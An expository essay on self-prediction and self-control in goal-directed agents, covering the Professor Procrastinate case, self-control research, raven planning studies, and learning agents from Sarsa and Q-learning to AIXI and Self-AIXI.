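# Self-prediction and self-control in goal-directed agents

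## Plans, impulses and the agent's later choices

Most goals take more than one step, and an agent that takes the first step has to rely on itself to take the rest. Self-prediction means forming expectations about one's own future actions. Self-control covers the ways an agent keeps a present urge or habit from overriding its plan. Philosophers and decision theorists have mostly asked how people should reason about lapses they foresee. Psychologists have measured how well people and other animals restrain themselves. Theorists of artificial agents have had to work out how a machine could predict a world that includes it.

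A standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in their 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. In Baker's retelling in *Knowing Yourself*, the professor is invited to review a friend's book. The friend is a clear thinker but a murky writer, so the professor's review would bring out contributions that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will never write it, and having no review is the worst outcome. Declining is better than that but worse than writing the review, presumably because somebody else will then review the book less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original case to a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith). The entry's version involves a graduate student's paper instead of a book but ranks the outcomes in the same order.

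Suppose, for illustration, that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting but not writing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the professor writes the review once he has accepted, then accepting is worth 10p on average, which is better than declining only if p is above 0.5. He does better to accept if p is 0.8, since accepting is then worth 8, and to decline if p is 0.2, since accepting is then worth only 2.

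Two professors could receive the same invitation, think equally well of the book, and be equally able to review it, yet do best by giving different answers, because one is likely to write the review if he accepts and the other is not. Neither needs a precise estimate of how likely he is to write it. If the true chance is 0.4 and a professor thinks it is 0.1, he declines, just as he would have with the right number. A wrong estimate changes his answer only if it falls on the other side of 0.5 from the true chance.

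How likely the agent must be to write for accepting to be worthwhile depends on the stakes. The threshold is (d − f)/(w − f), where w is the value of accepting and writing, d the value of declining, and f the value of accepting and failing to write. *Probabilism* (2023), a paper on how such chances bear on moral obligation, describes a doctor, Stella, who can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him (+10), the first alone harms him (−10), and with neither he stays as ill as he was (0). The threshold is again 0.5. In one variant, the first injection alone kills him, so Stella would need to be nearly certain she would give the second before she started. In another, he will die tomorrow anyway unless she cures him today, so a botched attempt does little further harm and even a modest chance of finishing makes it worth starting.

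This is more than ordinary caution because nothing stops the professor from writing. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, sets out the conditions that produce the difficulty. The best available course takes several acts over time. No outside obstacle or compulsion blocks it, and the agent knows how to carry it out. Starting and then abandoning it would be worse than never starting, and the agent is in a position to know all of this. If the course fails, it is because he freely did something else, which is why philosophers disagree about whether he ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later step can also fail through ignorance or lack of dexterity. The value of accepting at a given p is the same whatever the cause of failure, but the remedy differs.

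### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation, whether or not the agent represents the rule. A thermostat has a policy, and so does the professor. His is something like "if a task is not due today, do another task", though he may never have put it into words. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions, possibly conditional, that the agent represents and is set to carry out. For example, the professor might plan to read the book by Friday, draft the review over the weekend, and send it on Monday unless the last chapters need a second reading. He can hold this plan sincerely while his policy is to put things off, and when the two differ, the policy describes what he will do.

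An *impulse* is a tendency to respond now that will lead to action unless something prevents it. It may be a temptation or a routine, and it need not be bad. Most routines survive because they usually work. *Self-control* is any process by which an agent keeps an impulse from displacing its plan or goal. This deliberately broad definition includes resisting through effort, looking away from a temptation, and having a good habit that leaves nothing to resist.

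*Self-prediction* is forming an expectation about one's own future actions, as distinct from deciding on them. White imagines asking a friend who has come into money what he will do with it. The friend answers that he will probably gamble it away at the track, though he doesn't think he should. He has good evidence for this prediction, but he gives it where one would expect a decision. This is somewhat evasive, yet White does not conclude that people should never predict their own conduct. Suppose you would like to telephone your mother on Mother's Day and you know from many earlier calls that you will end up saying something cruel. You can decide now to be kind, but you can't treat the matter as settled, because you expect to abandon that decision once she asks about your love life. Sending an email may be the better choice, and you would see this only by predicting your own behavior.

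Predictions of this sort can also be favorable. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, observes that the discussion tends to focus on characters like Procrastinate, and instead considers people who expect to do what they have strong reason to do. A professor who correctly puts his chance of writing at 0.95 also relies on a prediction when he accepts.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose the professor accepts and no review appears. He may have misjudged himself. If he put p at 0.9 when it was 0.2, he valued accepting at 9 when it was worth 2, and gave up a sure 5 for it. *Language-based Games* (2013), a paper in game theory, describes how an error like this can recur. A smoker who believes he will quit tomorrow sees hardly any health benefit in quitting today instead, so he smokes today. If he believes the same thing each day, he keeps smoking, reasoning correctly each time from a false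 belief.

Or the professor may have judged himself correctly but not kept to the plan. He knew that his evenings were the weak point, put his chances at 0.6, accepted on good grounds (6 against 5), and then spent the evenings on other things. Better self-knowledge would not have got the review written. In a starker case from White, a man named Green has committed a serious crime and stands outside the police station, knowing that if he goes in to confess he will probably turn round and walk out again. If confessing is worth 100, walking out again −1 and staying outside 0, a one per cent chance of confessing is enough to make going in worthwhile. If Green then walks out, he has not mispredicted his own behaviour, since he knew this was the likely result.

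The missing review looks the same in either case, so one has to know what the professor expected beforehand to tell them apart. Even then, a single lapse is weak evidence, since a man who correctly puts his chances of success at 0.6 will fail four times in ten. A bad bet can also succeed by luck. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post about a professor who is overwhelmingly likely to fail, points out that this remains true of him even if he does accept and write the review.

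The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. A professor who misjudges himself could count how many of his last ten promised reviews he delivered. One who judges himself correctly has to change either his first choice or his later behaviour. *Language-based Games* gives some examples of how people change their later behaviour. People buy a year's gym membership because it makes them more likely to go, and Alice, who might forget a book tomorrow, leaves it on top of her keys. On this invitation, such measures help the professor only if they raise p enough to make accepting better than declining. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 gains him nothing, because he still does better by declining. Raising it to 0.7 makes accepting worth 7, which leaves him 2 better off than before.

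Some failures are hard to classify. People can forget a dinner party they were looking forward to, for example, without being tempted by anything else. In *Self-Control as Hybrid Skill*, Mylopoulos and Pacherie think that a person who knows he is forgetful and sets no alarm can still be blamed, because he correctly predicted that he might forget and did nothing about it. They also discuss the philosopher Sarah Stroud's observation that procrastinators can go wrong by adopting a vague plan when they need a specific one. Someone whose plan is "I'll review it sometime this spring" can put off the review on any particular evening without clearly breaking the plan.

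An agent can also misuse an accurate prediction, and in such cases White disagrees with the view, which he credits to Jackson, that one should simply compare expected values. Pierre knows an embarrassing secret that a friend told him in confidence. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal it one day, so he reasons that he may as well tell it now, while doing so would improve his standing with the popular crowd. Similarly, a man on a strict diet reasons that he'll never stick to it, so he has the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. Both calculations may be correct. White objects that Pierre treats his fault as fixed and benefits from it, whereas the person who sends the email is trying to limit the damage from theirs. This objection seems right. In the diet case, the man can also reason the same way at every lunch, so predicting failure can help cause it.

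### Temptation and routine

An "impulse" can be either a motivation or a routine that self-control has to overcome. Mylopoulos and Pacherie observe that philosophers usually picture self-control as resisting "hot" forces such as cravings, urges and emotions, which pull against what the agent judges best. They call this the motivational construal. The executive construal, which comes from a tradition in psychology, pictures self-control as overriding "cold" routines that a cue triggers and that conflict with what the agent intends.

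A dieter at a buffet judges that she would do best to have the salad, but then she sees the cake and wants it. If she takes the cake, she does so intentionally and can give a reason, perhaps even a decent one, such as that cake is pleasant. Her judgement and her craving compete over what she will intentionally do. She may never form an intention to eat the salad, despite her judgement, or she may form the intention and drop it at the dessert table. Philosophers dispute which of these failures should be called "weakness of will", and Mylopoulos and Pacherie see no need to choose.

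Suppose a surgeon is performing an operation she has done hundreds of times. Because this patient's anatomy is unusual, she intends to leave out the step that normally comes next, but she begins it anyway. She has no desire to perform that step and no second thoughts about leaving it out. If asked why she had started, she could only answer that it is what usually comes next. In Mylopoulos and Pacherie's own example, Joseph leaves the office meaning to stop at the dry cleaner, but familiar landmarks prompt him to follow his usual route, and he remembers the dry cleaning at his front door. The action that prevails in such cases may serve some goal, but the agent did not, in any strong sense, intend it.

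Telling the surgeon to want the right thing more strongly would be useless, since she already wants it. She and the dieter also need to use their attention differently. People often resist a temptation by turning their attention away from it, so the dieter probably needs to stop looking at the cake. The surgeon is more like the skilled athletes who, as Mylopoulos and Pacherie note, do well by focusing on the informative features of the scene. She needs to look harder at the anatomy in front of her. Both women can benefit from knowing in advance when they are likely to slip. A surgeon who knows where in the operation her hands tend to move too soon can plan to pause there, and a dieter who knows her weakness for cake can sit at the far end of the room.

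Plenty of behaviour, such as smoking, involves both craving and routine. Ease matters too. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe Lucy, who has an overdue paper to write and sits watching a moronic afternoon talk show. The programme hardly tempts her, but staying on the couch is much easier than starting the paper.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie use two kinds of case to argue against the idea that self-control is simply slow, deliberate thinking. A person can break a resolution to give up a drug by carefully planning how to get it, and someone with well-trained habits can keep a resolution while barely thinking about it.

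These cases raise three questions that apply to people, other animals and machines. The first is whether an agent needs self-prediction to act over several steps. The professor clearly benefits from it, but a colleague whose fixed policy is to decline every review gets his 5 each time without predicting his own behavior. The second is how restraint helps. Holding back a first response might improve performance by itself, or it might only make room for a better response that the agent must still find, just as the professor who turns down every distraction must still write the review. The third is when restraint does harm. The surgeon's routine was wrong for one patient but had been right for hundreds before. If she now pauses before every familiar step to check her hands, she will operate more slowly on patients for whom the routine is correct.

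## Whether acting in several steps requires self-prediction

The professor's colleague, who declines every review, never has to ask whether he would write one. But his rule works by keeping him out of tasks that take several steps. For an agent that takes such tasks on, there is a simple argument that it has to predict itself:

1. The worth of a first step depends on the steps that follow it.
2. The agent's own later states take those steps.
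3. So an agent that chooses first steps well must be sensitive to what its later states will do.
4. It can be sensitive to this only by predicting what they will do.
5. Therefore an agent that acts well over several steps must predict its own actions.

The first two premises have exceptions. If the patient is going to die tomorrow anyway, Stella, the doctor with two injections, can start the treatment without much thought about whether she will finish it. An architect who hands her drawings to a builder has to predict the builder rather than herself. Most long tasks aren't like this, and where both premises hold, the third follows fairly easily. If a professor's answer to the invitation had no connection with whether he would write the review, he would sometimes give the wrong answer.

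The fourth premise is much weaker, because evolution or training can build in the sensitivity. A marmot fattens up in its first summer, which is useful because it will then hibernate. It has never seen a winter and needs no expectation about what it will do in one. Marmots that ate too little before hibernating tended to die, and the survivors passed on both the fattening and the hibernating. Training can do the same for a machine by strengthening first steps that went well given what the machine did next.

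The marmot's habits could be called a prediction, but only in a loose sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that sense every successful policy contains predictions, so the fourth premise is true but trivial. One way to test for self-prediction in a stricter sense is to change what the agent will do later and see whether its first step changes before it has experienced any consequences of the change. A marmot on its way to a heated enclosure, where it will stay awake all winter, would presumably fatten up just the same.

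### Four grades of self-prediction

People find it hard to tickle themselves. In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) give the usual explanation that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and dampens them, so that touches from outside stand out. This requires a copy of the command just sent to the muscles (an *efference copy*) and a *forward model*, which predicts the sensation that command will cause.

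Nunes and colleagues built an artificial version, an agent that controls a simulated robot and sees it through a camera. A neural network receives a few video frames and the actions the agent is about to take, and predicts how the robot's body will look afterwards. They kept the part of the network that tracks the body small so that it would mainly represent what is easiest to predict, which is the robot itself. They also had the agent move randomly at first, because purposeful movements alone were not varied enough to learn from. When the robot picked up a hammer, the predictions came to include the hammer too. When they added this prediction task to two existing learning methods, agents needed less experience to learn most of the simulated tasks.

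The network makes useful predictions, but it takes the action as an input. It predicts how the arm will look if the robot swings the hammer, but not whether the robot will swing it. A person with an excellent forward model could still be very bad at predicting whether he'll write a review.

An agent that looks further ahead needs some view of its later choices. The simplest view is that it will choose optimally at every later step. A chess player takes this view when she works out a line of play by assuming she will make the best move she can find at each turn. An agent can instead estimate how it actually behaves, including its lapses, as the professor does when he puts his chance of writing at 0.2. This estimate may be just a number adjusted up or down with experience.

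An agent with an *explicit self-model* represents its own way of choosing, so it can work out what it would do in circumstances it has never faced. If the professor knows that he puts off anything without a deadline, he can infer that he would write the review if the editor set one, even though no editor ever has. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its own actions, also has an explicit self-model.

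### A walk along a cliff

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A standard textbook task shows the difference between assuming that one will choose optimally and estimating what one really does. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. *Numerical Computing with Python*, a programming book, uses a grid 4 cells high and 12 wide, with ten cliff cells. The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge for eleven, and down one, for a total of 13 moves.

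The agent usually makes the move it currently rates best, but one time in ten it picks a direction at random, which lets it discover routes it would otherwise never try. Since there are four directions, the chance of a random step down is 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.025.

The textbook compares two learning rules on this task. Both keep a table of values Q(S, A), meaning the total reward to expect after taking action A in cell S, and both adjust the relevant entry after each move. They differ in what they count as the value of the rest of the walk:

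Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Sarsa: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Here R is the reward for the move, S′ is the cell the agent has reached, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Q-learning uses the value of the best action a available in the new cell, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses A′, the action the agent does take next. (The name spells out the sequence: state, action, reward, state, action.)

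Suppose the agent moves right into an edge cell six moves from the goal. For a walker who never slips, going right from there is worth −6, going up or left is worth −8, and stepping down is worth −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for a new walk from the start). With these values in the table, the move into the cell is worth −1 − 6 = −7 under Q-learning. Under Sarsa, its value depends on the agent's next step, which is usually right but is down one time in forty. Averaged over many visits, the rest of the walk is worth (0.925 × −6) + (0.05 × −8) + (0.025 × −113), or about −8.8, so the move is worth about −9.8.

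The same risk applies at each cell along the edge, so the chance of passing ten cells without a random step down is 0.975^10, or about 0.78, and roughly 22 per cent of edge walks end in a fall. That is about 0.29 falls per completed crossing, or a loss of about 29 points. Random steps up or back change these figures slightly, and every route carries a further risk at the start, where a random step right goes into the cliff. One row higher, where the route takes 15 moves, the agent falls only if it slips down twice in a row, which has a chance of 0.000625 at each cell. The top row is safer still and takes 17 moves.

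In the textbook's results, Q-learning learns the values of the 13-move path along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer and safer path through the upper part of the grid. While both agents keep exploring, the Sarsa agent gets more reward per walk, even though the Q-learning agent has learned the better route. If the exploration rate shrinks gradually to zero, both eventually learn the optimal path.

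Q-learning's values for the cliff are correct for an agent that will stop exploring but misleading for one that won't. A professor who values an invitation at 10 because he could write the review reasons like Q-learning, while one who values it at 10p reasons like Sarsa.

An agent that assumes it will later make the best choice faces a separate problem when its value estimates are noisy. In another textbook example, one action ends the episode with a reward of zero. Another leads to a state with many options, whose rewards vary widely but average −0.1 for each option, so going there is always a mistake. After a few tries, some of the options will have given high rewards by luck, and an agent that values the state by its highest estimate will overrate it. Q-learning agents at first choose the bad action much more often than the good one. The bias nearly disappears when the agent keeps two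 independent sets of estimates, using one to pick the best-looking option and the other to estimate that option's value. An agent can therefore overrate its future choices without having any false belief about its own weaknesses.

It is less clear whether the Sarsa agent predicts itself. Its values reflect its random steps, but no entry in its table represents that it steps down one time in forty. If someone switched off its exploration, it would still take the long way round at first, and possibly forever, because it would no longer try anything else. An agent that stored its exploration rate separately could remove the random steps from its calculation and switch to the route along the edge immediately.

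A variant called Expected Sarsa predicts the agent's own behaviour, but only for the next action. It averages the values of the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's current policy, instead of waiting to see which one the agent takes. On the cliff task it did better than both of the other rules across a wide range of settings. The values it averages still come from past walks, so they too lag behind when the agent's behaviour changes.

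Sarsa is good evidence against the fourth premise as it stands. Training made the agent sensitive to its own later slips, so it chose better first steps without forming any expectation about those slips. The premise is more plausible for agents whose behaviour changes faster than they can relearn the consequences. For example, a professor who has just become a parent can't rely on the sense of which invitations to accept that he developed when his evenings were free.

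### Models of the world and models of oneself

People have long disagreed about whether capable agents need models of any kind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that simply act on what they perceive. By contrast, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a controller which keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which could be as simple as doing the same thing in every state.

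Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine by a set series of actions or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent's policy gives exactly one action for each history and goal. For every goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

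The proof works by putting the agent in front of such either-or goals and looking at what it does first. If a competent robot heads for the engineer, that is evidence that the repair was less likely to succeed. One can choose the alternatives so that the answers pin down a single probability. Suppose one option requires an action to have a certain outcome at most k times in a run of tries, and the other requires more than k. As k goes up, the agent will at some point switch from the second option to the first, and the switching point shows roughly how probable the outcome is. If P is the true probability and P̂ the one recovered in this way, then

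|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501, so an agent that manages very long tasks at all must have a lot of information about its environment. The bound is weak for rare events. With a probability of 0.01, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the recovered value may be off by 0.02, which is twice the probability, so the agent might have learned nothing about the event.

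Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for all goals that must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They do this by constructing a policy that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. This supports the idea that having to act over several steps makes a difference.

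They also tried their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The original proof covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later addressed partially observable ones.

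The theorem yields a model that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. As in the robot's forward model, the action is an input. Such a model can be used to calculate the results of any policy, including the agent's own, but only if the policy is already known. The proof does not require the agent to represent which action it will choose forty steps from now. The agent also makes no random moves and keeps the same policy throughout, so the set-up leaves out what made self-prediction useful on the cliff. A similar theorem about self-models would have to consider agents that do well even when their own reliability varies.

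Richens and colleagues show that the policy "contains" this information in the sense that an outsider could extract it. They don't claim that the agent uses the information to plan, or knows it in any deeper sense. But their standard is stricter than the loose notion of an implicit model, which lets one describe even an agent that acts purely at random as if it had beliefs and preferences. Such a description wouldn't show whether the agent had learned how its environment works. Their theorem concerns the environment's true probabilities and applies only to agents that succeed at many different goals, so it doesn't cover the marmot, which has only one seasonal routine.

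### Ravens and tokens

Animals can't report what they expect to do, so researchers infer planning from their choices. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave ravens two tasks for which the species has no natural predisposition. In one, a bird could open a box of food by putting a stone of the right size into it. In the other, it could trade a token to a person for food. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task.

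The birds first learned what the stone and the token were for, with five practice trials for the stone and 35 for the token. They also had a chance to find out that some other objects were useless. Then, at a different place and with neither the box nor the trading partner present, an experimenter offered them a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. After a delay the box or the trading partner appeared. In two of the four experiments the tray also held a piece of food that the ravens liked less than the eventual reward. Kabadayi and Osvath counted how often the birds took the useful object:

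| Delay before the object could be used | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A raven choosing at random would pick the useful object one time in four when the tray held no food and one time in five when it did. When the tray held food but no useful object, the ravens took the food every time. One bird had to drop out of the later stone experiments because she found a way to open the box without the stone.

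Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan in domains unrelated to their natural habit of hiding food. They emphasized the first trials, in which all the birds chose the useful object before they could have learned from the test itself. They also stressed the difference between the last two rows, arguing that the delay should not have mattered if the birds simply liked tokens.

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested whether simulated animals could produce the same results by learning alone. The animals store two kinds of value, one for performing a behaviour in response to a stimulus and one for the stimulus itself. After each event, both move a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next. A stimulus that regularly comes before food therefore acquires value of its own, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. This is why a trained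 animal will work for the sound of a clicker.

In the token task, Lind set the value of the good food at 6. The first time a simulated bird hands over a token and eats, the value of facing the person rises from 0 to 1.2. On the next trial, the value of the token moves a fifth of the way towards 1.2. Both values keep rising in this way and are very close to 6 after 35 trials, while the food on the tray is worth only 2. The bird then takes the token in nearly every test, including the first, though nothing in the model simulates the future. In a version without values for stimuli, the simulated birds never learned to choose the useful object and increasingly took the food on the tray.

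Lind simulated 500 animals in each procedure and in a similar study of orangutans and bonobos. The results matched the main patterns in both the raven and ape studies, including the ravens' better performance, which he attributes to their longer training and their experience with the useless objects. The model also accounts for the perfect scores when there was no delay, since birds in that experiment could collect a reward immediately after every correct choice. However, the simulated birds did worse than the real ones with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had grown up handling objects and dealing with people.

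In the token task, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. According to the simulation, a raven should almost never have taken the food on the tray instead of the token, but the ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials with a 15-minute delay. This gives little support to the planning account, because a planner who wants the better food should take the token too. The ravens may have done this just because the two foods were closer in value than 6 and 2. Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured how strongly the birds preferred one to the other.

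Lind concluded only that associative learning can't be ruled out as an explanation for these results. That seems right, and it undercuts the argument from the first trials, because the training had already given the objects their value. Even before the raven study, *Great apes can defer exchange*, which Osvath co-wrote, had conceded that apes in a similar task might choose an object because it had been heavily reinforced.

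Critics of the raven study had already suggested that learning could explain its results, and Osvath and Kabadayi replied to them in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). They defined flexible planning as deciding about futures beyond what one can currently perceive, in domains for which one has no predisposition. Lind observes that his simulated animals meet this definition, so meeting it doesn't show which mechanism the ravens use. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) wrote that the report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and called for experiments that explicitly test the alternatives. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, lists raven planning among the open disputes but argues that learning by association can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks can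 get round a barrier by first moving away from the object they want, without any previous experience of such problems. There was a similar dispute about New Caledonian crows, in which Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) wrote *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* in reply to a comment entitled "New test, old problems".

Even if the ravens planned, they may not have predicted their own actions. Taking a token is useful only if the bird later hands it over, and in the first experiment the ravens exchanged 77.6 per cent of the tokens they took. Lind's learning rule accounts for the failed exchanges in the same way as Sarsa. The value of taking a token depends on what followed in the past, including the times when the bird failed to trade, and no part of the model represents the bird's reliability.

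Some experiments on food-hiding birds come closer to self-prediction. Kabadayi and Osvath cite studies in which scrub-jays and Eurasian jays stored food to suit a hunger they would have later but didn't yet have. A bird that does this is responding to a future state of itself. Lind accepts that his model doesn't yet cover these results. But jays depend on hidden food, and he thinks inherited specialisations are probably involved. If so, the jays may be more like the marmot than the professor.

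### When an agent needs to regulate itself

Kabadayi and Osvath treat self-control as essential to planning, because an impulsive animal stays stuck in its immediate surroundings. In a Lund University press release, Osvath also listed inhibitory skills among the abilities that planning tasks require. But one sort of agent can carry out plans of any length because it has no impulses to inhibit.

The reason lies in a principle that the mathematician Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s. If a plan is optimal, then whatever state its first step leads to, the rest of the plan is optimal from that state on. Otherwise one could replace the ending with a better one and improve the whole plan, which would mean that it hadn't been optimal to begin with. In symbols, the value of a state s is

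V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a professor satisfies this equation. On Monday he calculates that accepting the invitation is best, because he can then write the review and get 10. On Friday he recalculates. His values haven't changed and his picture of the situation was correct, so he gets the same answer and wants to write. If he also reliably does what he has concluded is best, he writes. No impulse pulls against the plan at any stage, so he doesn't need willpower or reminders.

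He has little need to study his own habits either. The "max" in the equation stands for his assumption that he will choose the best action later, which is true in his case. Once he knows what would be best on Friday, he knows what he will do. Q-learning makes the same assumption, which caused problems for the cliff-walking agent because it would take random steps whatever its table contained.

An agent needs regulation when one of the conditions fails. The professor's values may not be stable. By Friday evening he may prefer television to writing, even though neither is more or less attractive than he expected. When he recalculates, he gets a different answer, and he will keep to his Monday plan only if something protects it.

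His model may also have been wrong. Perhaps the book is three times as long as he thought, or somebody else has already published an excellent review of it. A new calculation will again depart from the old plan, but this time he is right to follow it. He needed better information, and self-control would only have kept him working on a review that was no longer worth writing. But if his mistake was about himself, such as wrongly believing that he'd feel like writing on Friday, he may need a restraint he never prepared.

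Finally, he may be unable to rely on himself to do what he decides. The surgeon's values and model are sound, but her hands start the usual next step before a new calculation could stop them.

Behaviour that looks like self-control doesn't show that any of these conditions has failed. Lind's simulated ravens pass up the food on the tray because the token has become worth more to them. He points out that shore crabs and great tits turn down poor food when better food is plentiful, and that a hunting cat may have learned to wait in the same way it learned to pounce, because waiting has been rewarded. None of these animals has to be suppressing an impulse. An observer who sees only that an animal declined a small reward can't tell whether it overcame an impulse or had none strong enough to matter, and the standard tests of inhibition in animals have the same problem.

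When an agent's execution is unreliable, it can either allow for its slips or try to make fewer. The Sarsa agent allows for them by walking further from the cliff. It could make fewer by exploring less, but exploring is how it finds better routes. A fall loses the agent a little over 100 points, counting the wasted steps, while the row above the edge takes only 2 extra moves. By a rough calculation, the edge is the better route only if the exploration rate is somewhere below 0.01. An agent that halved its rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would fall less often but should still keep away from the edge, just as the professor who raised his chances from 0.2 to 0.4 should still have declined.

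## Theoretical artificial agents that predict their own actions

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power and starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. AIXI always takes the action it has calculated to be best, so it does not need to study its own past behavior to predict what it will do. Theorists use it as a standard for how well any agent could do when it has to learn about its environment from scratch, and several theoretical agents that predict their own actions are modified versions of it.

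### AIXI

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments start with more weight.

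Each percept increases the weight of the environments that gave it a high probability. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13. The simpler one starts with eight times the weight. If it gives each new percept a probability of 0.5 while the other gives 0.9, the more complicated environment has more weight after four percepts.

AIXI's forecast, ξ, is the weighted average of what all these environments predict. To choose an action, it looks ahead over m turns:

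a₁ = argmax over a₁ of Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [r₁ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here a, e and r are the action, percept and reward on each turn. Working from the right of the formula, AIXI finds the best last action for every way the first m − 1 turns could go. Knowing what it would do last, it finds the best action before that, and so on back to the present. With two actions and two possible percepts, looking 20 turns ahead means comparing about a trillion histories. No computer could run AIXI exactly anyway, because no program can calculate ξ exactly.

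As in Bellman's equation, every "max" after the first stands for the assumption that the agent will choose the best action later. AIXI satisfies this assumption by definition.

AIXI can rely on this only because it is outside the world it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and points out that they must be larger than their environments. AIXI is also not among its own hypotheses, because these include only what programs can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's choices. If two AIXI agents met, neither could consider the correct hypothesis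 about the other.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI has to repeat its search after every percept. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the weighted average of environments and adds a weighted average of policies that it might be following, called ζ. On each turn it does the following:

1. It forecasts its own behaviour. If policy π has weight ω(π), the forecast probability of action a is ζ(a) = Σ ω(π) π(a).
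2. It calculates the value of each available action, assuming that it will behave as forecast from then on.
3. It takes the action with the highest value.
4. It multiplies the weight of each policy by π(a)/ζ(a), where a is the action it took, so policies that predicted this action gain weight. When the percept arrives, it updates the weights of the environments in the same way.

The value in step 2 is

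Q(h, a) = Σ over π of ω(π | h) × Σ over ν of w(ν | h) × Q^π_ν(h, a)

where h is the history so far, w(ν | h) is the current weight of environment ν, and Q^π_ν(h, a) is the reward to expect in ν from taking a now and letting π choose every later action. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each turn. There is only one maximization, over the present action.

Suppose the professor reasons this way about an invitation, with the same values as before. He gives a weight of 0.4 to policies under which he would write and 0.6 to policies under which he would not. Accepting is then worth 4 and declining is worth 5, so he declines. AIXI would value accepting at 10.

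Self-AIXI can improve because the best available action is worth at least as much as the behaviour it predicted for itself. Taking that action gives it new evidence about its own policy, so it next predicts a slightly better agent. Over time, its self-model ζ can learn to predict the improvements themselves. Catt and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search will recommend.

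They prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. If V* is the best value that any policy could achieve according to ξ, and V^S is the value that Self-AIXI achieves, then

E[V*(h) − V^S(h)] → 0 as the number of turns grows

where E is the average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in its true environment. The proof has three conditions. The true environment must be among those the agent considers. Its own policy must be among the policies it considers. It must also be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its forecast behaviour must not fall much further short of the best behaviour after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this last condition except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

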